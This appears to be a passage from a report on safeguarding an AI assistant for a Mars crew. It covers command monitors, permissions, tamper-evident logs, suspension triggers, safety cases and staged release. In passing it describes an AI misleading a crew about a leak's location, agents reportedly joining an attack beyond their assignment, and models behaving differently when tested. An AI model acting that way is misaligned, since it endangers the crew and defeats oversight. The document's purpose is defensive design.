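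*Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) proposes Glass Box, a monitor for small uncrewed satellites. The monitor runs six checks on a command, then approves it, replaces it with a safe default or blocks it. Every approved command gets an "explainability score" between 0 and 1, the weighted share of checks it passed. But a command must pass all six to be approved, so this score is always 1. An engineer would learn more from the measured values in the log.

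For some functions, a programme could avoid flying the AI. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses AI only during design, to search for a simple controller that a computer can prove safe, and the spacecraft then carries that controller. This would suit tasks such as docking, but nobody can design a fixed controller in advance for an unexplained fault.

### What a monitor cannot judge

Suppose the cabin is slowly losing air, and the AI tells the crew that the leak is in the laboratory when it is in the sleeping quarters. The pressure is still within limits and the AI has sent no command, so the monitor has nothing to block, and the crew may spend an hour searching the wrong module. A monitor also has no reading against which to check a reassuring lie or bad advice about a quarrel.

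Simple automatic checks can sometimes limit the consequences of an AI teammate's wrong diagnosis. A program can reject a drug dose that is too high for a patient's weight, and a hatch control can prevent someone from being locked inside a leaking module. But the program cannot tell whether the patient has the disease, and the hatch control cannot find the leak. To check the diagnosis, the crew needs a second source of information, such as a handheld leak detector.

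The AI's stated confidence is a poor safeguard. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that a model can be confident but wrong about conditions that were not in its training data. They work for the company behind GURU, a system in which learned models make proposals, fixed rules check them and a validated physics model decides. This design works where such a physics model exists, but no equation can determine what is causing an astronaut's chest pain.

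### Layers of protection

Nuclear engineers assume that any single safeguard can fail, so they use several in sequence, an approach called defence in depth. The table applies the International Atomic Energy Agency's five levels of defence to a crew's AI.

| Purpose in a nuclear plant | Equivalent aboard |
|---|---|
| Prevent abnormal operation | Tests before launch and narrow permissions |
| Detect and correct abnormal operation | Monitor and independent alarms |
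| Control the accidents that designers planned for | Backup controllers and emergency procedures |
| Limit a severe accident | Masks, and hatches that isolate a damaged module |
| Protect people outside the plant | Little or none, because the crew has nowhere to go |

A Mars ship lacks the fifth level, so the other four matter more. They also must not share causes of failure. If two monitors each miss one dangerous command in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss one dangerous command in a million. If 5 percent of each monitor's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both will miss about one in 20,000.

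Identical software is an obvious reason that several layers of protection might fail together. Grosvenor and colleagues cite operating experience that the main concern of this kind in digital nuclear controls is a fault present in every copy of a program. The usual defence is diversity, which means using layers that work in different ways. Britain's Sizewell B reactor, for example, has a computer-based protection system and a second one that uses magnetic logic instead of software. Similarly, a crew's oxygen monitor could be a small electronic circuit without software.

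### Permissions, alarms and logs

An AI does not need the same authority in every part of a job. Jones, Stafford and colleagues, in *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, use a scale that rates automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An assistant could therefore collect all the telemetry automatically while people carry out every repair. A crew could use permissions such as these:

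| Permission | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Read data and look up procedures | Find the checklist for a coolant leak | Data can flow to the AI but not back |
| Recommend | Suggest that a sensor has drifted | The crew checks another source |
| Make small, reversible changes | Adjust the oxygen target | Monitor and backup |
| Carry out hazardous commands | Vent a tank | A named astronaut confirms |
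| Never allowed | Silence an alarm or edit a log | No connection exists |

The ship's hardware and conventional software should enforce these limits, because written instructions to the model are not enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents joined an attack even though they recognised it was outside their assignment. For an assistant that only advises, engineers can install a one-way data link, which physically cannot carry commands back to the ship.

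Alarms for fire, pressure, oxygen and carbon dioxide need their own sensors, batteries and sounders, and should work even when the AI's computer is off. The AI can help explain an alarm, but only a person should be able to silence it.

Logs help only if the AI cannot rewrite them. A separate computer can record every input, answer and command in storage that allows new entries but no changes. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that the codes no longer match if an entry is later edited. This would not expose an entry that was false when the AI wrote it, so the recorder should take commands and sensor readings directly from the ship's systems. Jones and colleagues found barriers to gathering and sharing information about anomalies in space, and they recommend documenting them better. Near misses with a crew's AI should also be carefully documented, within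 the rules that protect private conversations.

### Carrying on without the AI

The crew needs a physical switch that cuts the AI's power and data links. The switch must leave the monitor, alarms and life support running, or the crew may be afraid to use it. The programme can test this during a simulated mission by switching the AI off in the middle of a repair.

A printed chart is a good fallback for common emergencies. In HERA, crews got much the same help from a one-page chart as from Daphne-AT. For longer procedures, a simple searchable tablet without AI would be easier to use than thick manuals. The crew must keep both up to date, because a chart printed before launch may show a valve they have since bypassed.

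Drills without the AI keep the crew able to diagnose faults on their own. Urgent incidents on the space station come about seven months apart. At that rate, a crew that always used the AI might go three years without diagnosing a serious fault themselves. One unannounced drill a month would give them about 33 chances to practise in 1,000 days. Much longer gaps between drills would be risky, since doctors in one study found fewer growths when working without an AI after only three months of using one. The programme should adjust the schedule if the crew's results get worse.

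### Updates and suspension

Hobbs and colleagues expect spacecraft to start with models that change only on the ground, then receive periodic updates, and perhaps eventually train models aboard. They note that engineers have not yet established concrete steps for verifying any of these approaches. A cautious procedure for updating a crew's assistant would start with regression tests, which run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, using a copy of the onboard computer, to find anything the new version does worse.

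The ship would then check the file's digital signature and run the new version silently alongside the old one. The crew could switch over during a quiet week and keep the old version in case of trouble. Sending the file is the easier part. *Satellite Intelligence* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives typical speeds of 30 to 100 megabits a second for small satellites near Earth. At 30 megabits a second, a 5-gigabyte model takes 22 minutes to send. Over a Mars link of 1 megabit a second, it would take 11 hours.

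The programme should decide before launch what would suspend the AI's permissions. Good triggers include:

- an attempt to use a forbidden command or change a log
- a dangerous recommendation, even if the crew caught it
- a damaged model file, or answers that differ from those of the copy on Earth
- failure of the independent monitor
- an unusual number of interventions by the monitor

Engineers can set the last threshold from trials. If the monitor intervenes on a healthy system once a month on average, and the interventions are independent, it will intervene four or more times in about 2 percent of months. A rule that suspends the system at the fourth intervention in a month would suspend a healthy system about once every four years.

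The AI can be suspended from some tasks while the crew keeps using it for others. If the AI issued a forbidden command, the ship's systems could immediately remove the AI's ability to act but still let the crew use it to find procedures. If it gave dangerous medical advice, the crew could stop using it for medicine while engineers investigated. The crew and the ground should both have to agree before it gets its permissions back.

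### What the ground can still monitor

Mission control cannot supervise an AI near Mars in real time. In the oxygen example, the open valve raises the level to the upper limit in 20 minutes, but at the greatest distance a reading takes 22 minutes to reach Earth. A command to close the valve would take another 22 minutes to arrive. Controllers could easily help with the slow fall towards the lower limit, because it takes 15 hours.

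They can also look for patterns that a busy crew might miss, such as the AI's recommendations slowly becoming less accurate or the crew no longer checking them. Ten written consultations a day, with the data behind them, might come to 200 kilobytes, which even a slow link of 100 kilobits a second could send in 16 seconds.

Engineers can give the copy on Earth the same inputs as the one on the spacecraft and compare their answers. Language models often choose words partly at random, so both copies must use the same random numbers. Even then, small differences between processors may change some words. A large difference in meaning could be an early sign of radiation damage. Both copies may also give the same wrong answer, so experts should compare the AI's diagnoses with what the crew eventually found.

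### Who should have the final say

Some engineers want a person to make every consequential decision. Grosvenor and colleagues write that language models have no place automating consequential safety decisions, and want people to remain able to override the system. NASA's confirmation rule for hazardous commands reflects a similar concern, and nearly all the astronauts Anderson surveyed wanted a permanent override. A person can notice something that the sensors do not measure, and can be held accountable for the decision.

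The argument against requiring a person's approval is that people are sometimes too slow, or unconscious. The F-16 rescues support this argument, and NASA already requires automatic aborts during a launch from Earth. Approval also gives little protection if the person giving it is not paying attention.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how badly human supervision can fail. An Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross its path. It identified the collision risk with 1.2 seconds left, then waited a second because Uber had added a delay to avoid unnecessary hard braking. The design relied on the operator in the driver's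 seat to handle such emergencies.

The operator had been looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The board named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak measures against complacency among the contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. An astronaut asked to approve an AI's commands for 1,000 days would have even more time to become complacent.

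However, the crash does not support giving the AI more authority, because the AI failed first. A separate safeguard might have prevented the death. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Giving a simple, verified system the authority to act within seconds resolves much of the dispute. Auto GCAS can act without determining why the pilot has stopped responding, just as an oxygen backup can act without determining why the AI left a valve open. A language model would be a poor choice for such jobs because it may take minutes to answer.

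The difficult case is when the crew is unconscious from an unknown cause, such as a toxic gas that the ship's sensors do not detect. Nobody aboard can approve an action, and a reply from Earth may take most of an hour. The AI should first sound an alarm and give the crew a fixed time to respond. If nobody responds, letting the AI act could be better than doing nothing, provided it can choose only from a short list of reversible actions that the crew approved in advance. For example, it might increase the airflow through the filters, but not vent the cabin.

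The harm from false activations could still outweigh the benefit. Suppose a mission has a 10 percent chance of such an emergency, and the AI would save the crew half the time. The AI would then lower the chance of losing the crew by 5 percentage points. If each false activation had a 1 in 200 chance of killing the crew, ten of them would cancel the benefit. The programme should therefore give the AI this authority only if trials, including ones with sleeping crews and broken microphones, show that false activations are rare and do little harm.

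## Combining the evidence: safety cases and staged release

A programme with test scores, crew trials and onboard safeguards for its AI assistant must still decide whether together they are enough. Engineers in several industries set out the reasoning for such decisions in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use and setting. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the usual definition to the British military standard Def Stan 00-56.

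### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a Mars programme wants to fly an assistant that diagnoses life-support faults and recommends repairs. The assistant has an advisory role, so the astronauts make every repair themselves. The safety case starts with a top claim, which could be:

> On a mission of up to 1,000 days, a crew of four that uses the assistant as approved is less likely to lose someone to a life-support fault than the same crew with charts, displays and delayed advice from Earth.

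In the argument, the programme explains why the top claim follows from a few narrower claims, and it supports each of those with evidence. It also has to list its assumptions, for example that the ship's scrubber behaves like the one tested. It then states its known doubts, including unfavourable results and questions that no test has answered.

The top claim here is a comparison because NASA sets no numerical limit on how often an AI adviser may be wrong. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) accepts an existing system as a benchmark for risk, along with published standards and the views of experts and users.

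The comparison also changes how much testing the assistant needs. Suppose a mission has five serious life-support faults, and the assistant cuts the crew's chance of fatally mishandling each one from 4 percent to 2 percent. That prevents an average of 0.1 disasters per mission. Suppose the crew also consults the assistant 1,000 times about minor faults and catches nine in ten of its dangerous answers. If every uncaught one is fatal, a rate of one dangerous answer in 1,000 would cancel the benefit. By the 3/n bound, about 3,000 trials without a dangerous answer would show that the rate is below that, compared with 284,000 for the stricter target in the earlier example. But this argument depends on the improvement from 4 to 2 percent, which nobody has measured.

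### From reactors to learned systems

In Britain, nuclear operators need a safety case to keep their site licence, and the Ministry of Defence requires one for its equipment. Railway companies also needed one from 1994 until the rules changed in 2006. A safety case requires the operator to explain why its design is safe, rather than only follow a regulator's design rules. This suits new technology, for which nobody has written good rules yet, but it also lets the operator choose the argument most favourable to its design.

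Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York adapted the method to machine learning. Their AMLAS process has six stages, from defining the component's job to installing the trained model. At each stage, developers gather evidence and use it to fill in a template argument. They also have to make the safety requirements measurable. In one AMLAS example, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a person may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.

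A network that detects failing scrubbers can have an equally measurable target, but writing one for a language model's free-text advice is much harder. AMLAS also concentrates on models that developers train on labelled examples before use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to one such model, a pedestrian detector for a car's emergency brake. Even for this narrow task, the process requires 34 pieces of evidence.

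AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements given to the component are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to prove that they are. The fault assistant's safety case would therefore have to be part of a safety case for the whole ship.

UL 4600 gives long lists of topics that a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should consider, but the developer decides what "safe" means. The standard first appeared in 2020, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced its extension to trucks. The standard (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023) assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision and excludes questions about a driver's vigilance, so it would be little help with the fault assistant's biggest problem, whether astronauts notice bad advice.

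AI developers have begun to adopt the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to build or release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

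The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the accompanying guidelines, which cover training but not deployment. They recommend secure test environments, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. A crew system needs similar safeguards, and its safety case must also argue that they are sufficient. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that AI developers' safety cases fall short of established practice in other industries.

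### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in an area with no fire suppression system. The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

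The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Haddon-Cave review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Yet it did not properly address 40 percent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Because of that belief, preparing the case became mostly paperwork.

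Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told nuclear engineers that many military safety cases were self-fulfilling prophecies. The people who wrote them set out to argue that an aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for ways it might be unsafe. The aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in its safety case, and few knew about it. He noted similar failings on the railways. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

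A Mars programme would face the same temptation. After ten years of designing a ship and training a crew around an assistant, its managers would find it very hard to leave the assistant behind. They could also come to believe it was safe after a few years without an incident on the space station.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted them to be shorter, with front-line staff taking a major role in writing them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" as a reminder that the risk remains.

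### Guarding against advocacy

An independent reviewer, which critics of safety cases often recommend, does not guarantee safety. The Nimrod had an independent adviser and still crashed. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, this assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The fault assistant needs a more sceptical reviewer, who writes test cases that its developers never see. A hundred hidden cases are too few to prove the assistant safe, but they can expose failures that the developers missed because their own tests were too easy. If the assistant answered 5 percent of such cases dangerously, a hundred cases would give the reviewer a 99 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous answer.

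The programme should also include evidence against its own claim in the safety case. Haddon-Cave endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly at York to argue that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, and to point out what still needs fixing. The fault assistant's safety case should report prominently that Daphne-AT showed no clear benefit in HERA and that wrong suggestions misled radiologists. For each such result, the programme should explain why it does not apply, change the design, or leave it as an open doubt.

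Reviewers can also express their confidence as percentages. If the top claim depends on three supporting claims and reviewers are 90 percent confident in each, their confidence that all three are true may be as low as 70 percent (1 − 3 × 0.1). To guarantee at least 95 percent confidence in all three, they need about 98 percent in each. Such percentages are partly guesswork, so they are more useful for finding the weakest claim than for setting a pass mark.

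Confidence in the system's safety should also be updated while it is in use. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to detect when a safety case no longer holds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers explain how each indicator contributes to safety and monitor whether the indicators work as expected.

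For the fault assistant, one indicator could be how often the crew catches errors planted in monthly drills. If the crew really catches nine in ten, the chance that it misses three or more of the first five is less than 1 percent. That many misses would therefore be a strong reason to doubt the nine-in-ten figure and restrict the assistant.

### The evidence for the fault assistant today

The top claim could rest on these three supporting claims:

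| Supporting claim | Evidence available today | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely gives dangerous advice and admits when it does not know | Daphne-AT was almost always right about faults its designers had entered | No measured failure rate for a flight configuration; conduct tests cover other models; few real emergencies to test it on |
| The crew handles faults better with it and catches most of its errors | Students resolved 4.1 of five faults with Daphne-AT and 2.7 without; HERA crews were not significantly faster | No trials of complete crews with planted errors, or of use beyond 45 days |
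| The crew can recover from an uncaught error or the loss of the assistant | HERA crews worked about as fast with a one-page chart; NASA requires an off switch and other sources of information | No test of all the safeguards together, or of a crew that loses the assistant after a year |

This evidence supports only the claim that an assistant giving nearly perfect advice can help inexperienced people handle familiar faults when the alternative is a manual. That claim is much narrower than the top claim, which the evidence does not support.

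The second claim is the weakest. It also affects the third, because a crew that relies on a helpful assistant may lose the skills needed to recover when the assistant fails. Reviewers who approved each claim separately could miss this connection.

### A staged programme

Developers have to gather the missing evidence in an order that limits the danger to people. *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations* (Anderson and Simske, 2025) proposes starting with simulations, then adding real spacecraft hardware and astronauts in simulators. Next, the AI would run passively alongside people or existing automation, without authority, possibly first on an uncrewed cargo ship. On the ISS, it would start with low-risk tasks, such as scheduling, and later take part in decisions.

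The table applies this sequence to the fault assistant. "Published" steps come from Anderson and Simske, while "inferred" ones extend their plan.

| Stage | Question it answers | Authority allowed | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench tests | Is the advice sound and honest? | None | Published |
| Simulator | Do trained crews do better with it? | Recommends repairs in simulated emergencies | Published |
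| Silent running beside a station crew | Can it diagnose faults from live data? | None; the crew does not see its output | Published |
| Analog missions | Does the benefit last through months of isolation? | Recommends repairs to the habitat | Inferred |
| Low Earth orbit | Does it help a real crew in weightlessness? | Scheduling first, then recommendations that Houston checks | Published, except Houston's check |
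| Lunar missions | Can a crew use it without Houston's help? | Recommends; Houston can intervene | Inferred |
| Mars | Does the safety case still hold? | Recommends; the crew decides | Inferred |

Anderson and Simske would let the AI take part in decisions once astronauts have come to trust it. But trust is a poor test of readiness, because it did not clearly follow accuracy in the Texas A&M experiment. The conditions below are all inferred, mostly from the trial sizes and failures in the earlier evidence. The assistant must also pass each stage before starting the next, except that silent running can overlap with the simulator and analog stages.

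| Stage | Conditions for entry | Conditions for exit | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench tests | Fixed version, operating limits and list of hazards | No dangerous answer in 3,000 independent cases; no serious breach in 100 conduct scenarios | Any dangerous answer: repair it and restart the count |
| Simulator | Realistic alarms and sensor faults | Crews resolve more faults than with a chart, and catch 29 of 29 planted errors | Crews follow a planted error: redesign the display or training |
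| Silent running | Bench tests passed; station safety approval; one-way data link | No dangerous diagnosis in 145 serious alarms | Clearly worse results than on simulated data: return to the bench |
| Analog missions | Crew consent and privacy rules | The benefit lasts eight months, and crews cope when it is switched off | Skills fall behind those of crews without it: return to the simulator |
| Low Earth orbit | Controllers ready to check every recommendation | A year of regular use without a dangerous recommendation | A dangerous recommendation: return to silent running |
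| Lunar missions | Radiation tests of the computer | Crews resolve drills under a Mars-length delay | Undetected memory damage, or a rescue by Houston: return to orbit or the bench |
| Mars | Independent approval and fresh crew consent | The crew's return | A suspension trigger: restrict it to looking up procedures |

Elapsed time alone is a weak condition for ending a stage. At the station's average rate, there is an 18 percent chance that a year will pass without an urgent incident, so the orbital stage also needs drills. The lunar stage needs an artificial communication delay, because a signal takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. Controllers could watch live data but hold back their advice for 20 minutes or more, intervening sooner if the crew were in danger.

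AI companies have shown that sending a system back is practical. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model used internally for long tasks. When it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the monitoring and then restored limited access. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. A crew on the way to Mars, however, can only reduce the assistant's tasks.

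The main practical objection to a staged programme is that it is slow. Silent running alone would take about five years, and by launch the assistant could be many years behind the best models on Earth. If developers replaced the model halfway through, most of the earlier test results would no longer apply. Findings about people, such as which displays help them spot errors, would probably carry over better. A programme could therefore allow one planned replacement before the orbital stage, with new bench tests and a shorter crew trial. After that, developers should accept an older model that they understand.

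### If the assistant may operate valves

Suppose the programme now wants the assistant to open and close certain life-support valves by itself. The top claim must name the valves and the limits on their use. The programme must also rewrite the argument, because an astronaut would no longer check each action.

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 valve movements in place of the 1,000 minor consultations, and the benefit in emergencies stays the same. With no crew to catch nine in ten errors, the assistant breaks even at one dangerous command in 10,000, and testers need about 30,000 clean trials. If an independent monitor blocks 99 in 100 dangerous commands, the assistant can issue one dangerous command in 100 and still break even, so 300 clean trials would be enough. Most of the proof would then concern the monitor, which is simple enough for engineers to verify.

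But the monitor can block 99 in 100 dangerous commands only if nearly all of them push a reading towards a limit. If the assistant tries to isolate the wrong cooling loop while every reading is still normal, the monitor may let the command through. The programme would have to show that such commands are rare, or that the crew would have time to reverse them.

All three supporting claims change:

- The claim about advice must also cover commands. Engineers can no longer argue that the assistant has no way to send one, and they must repeat the conduct tests with the valve controls, since some models behaved much worse with a robot arm than in chat.
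- The claim that the crew catches errors gives way to a claim that the monitor and backup keep oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits.
- The claim about recovery must cover a valve that sticks, a sensor that misleads both the assistant and the monitor, and a crew that is asleep.

The assistant should go back to bench tests and repeat the stages. During silent running, a computer could record the commands the assistant would have sent, and engineers could compare them with what the crew did. Anderson and Simske's cargo ship would then be a good place to connect the assistant to real valves, because a mistake there could not suffocate anyone. NASA's confirmation rule would still apply to hazardous commands after the assistant passed.

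### Who should decide

The assistant's developers should write most of its safety case because they know the system best, but someone else should approve it. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority with no responsibility for a programme's cost or schedule. Britain made a similar change after the Nimrod inquiry. By December 2009, the government had accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new system of duty holders, who are personally responsible for safety.

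AI companies rely more on their own staff. OpenAI's safety decisions may go to an internal advisory group, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the industry's testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

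Outside review may not be enough if the people inside are careless. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 because he thought AI companies were not careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which he argues that the problem lies deeper than rules and laws, in the companies' culture. This is one person's account, but the Nimrod inquiry reached a similar conclusion about people who had all the necessary safety forms to fill in but little doubt that the aircraft was safe.

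For a crew system, a supplier's safety case can count as evidence, but the agency's technical authority should have access to the flight configuration, money for its own tests, and the power to refuse approval. The authority will need to hire AI specialists, because engineers who can judge a pressure valve may have no experience with language models. A named official should then accept the remaining risk in writing.

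Whether the crew should have a veto is harder to settle. They bear the risk, and Anderson's respondents all wanted to take part in developing the system. An adviser is also useless to a crew that refuses to work with it. But astronauts don't approve every pump and circuit on their ship, and one person's refusal could deprive the other three of something that protects them. Astronauts also may not consent freely if they expect to lose their seat on the flight for objecting.

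A reasonable compromise is to ask the crew for their consent as a group, by secret ballot, after the technical authority has approved the assistant and before training depends on it. Before voting, they should have taken part in the trials and received a few plain pages on the known doubts about the assistant. Their consent should cover only the authority they were asked about, so letting the assistant operate valves later would need a new vote. The programme must be willing to launch without the assistant if they vote no. If the ship could not fly safely without it, the third supporting claim would be false, because the crew could lose the assistant at any point during the flight.
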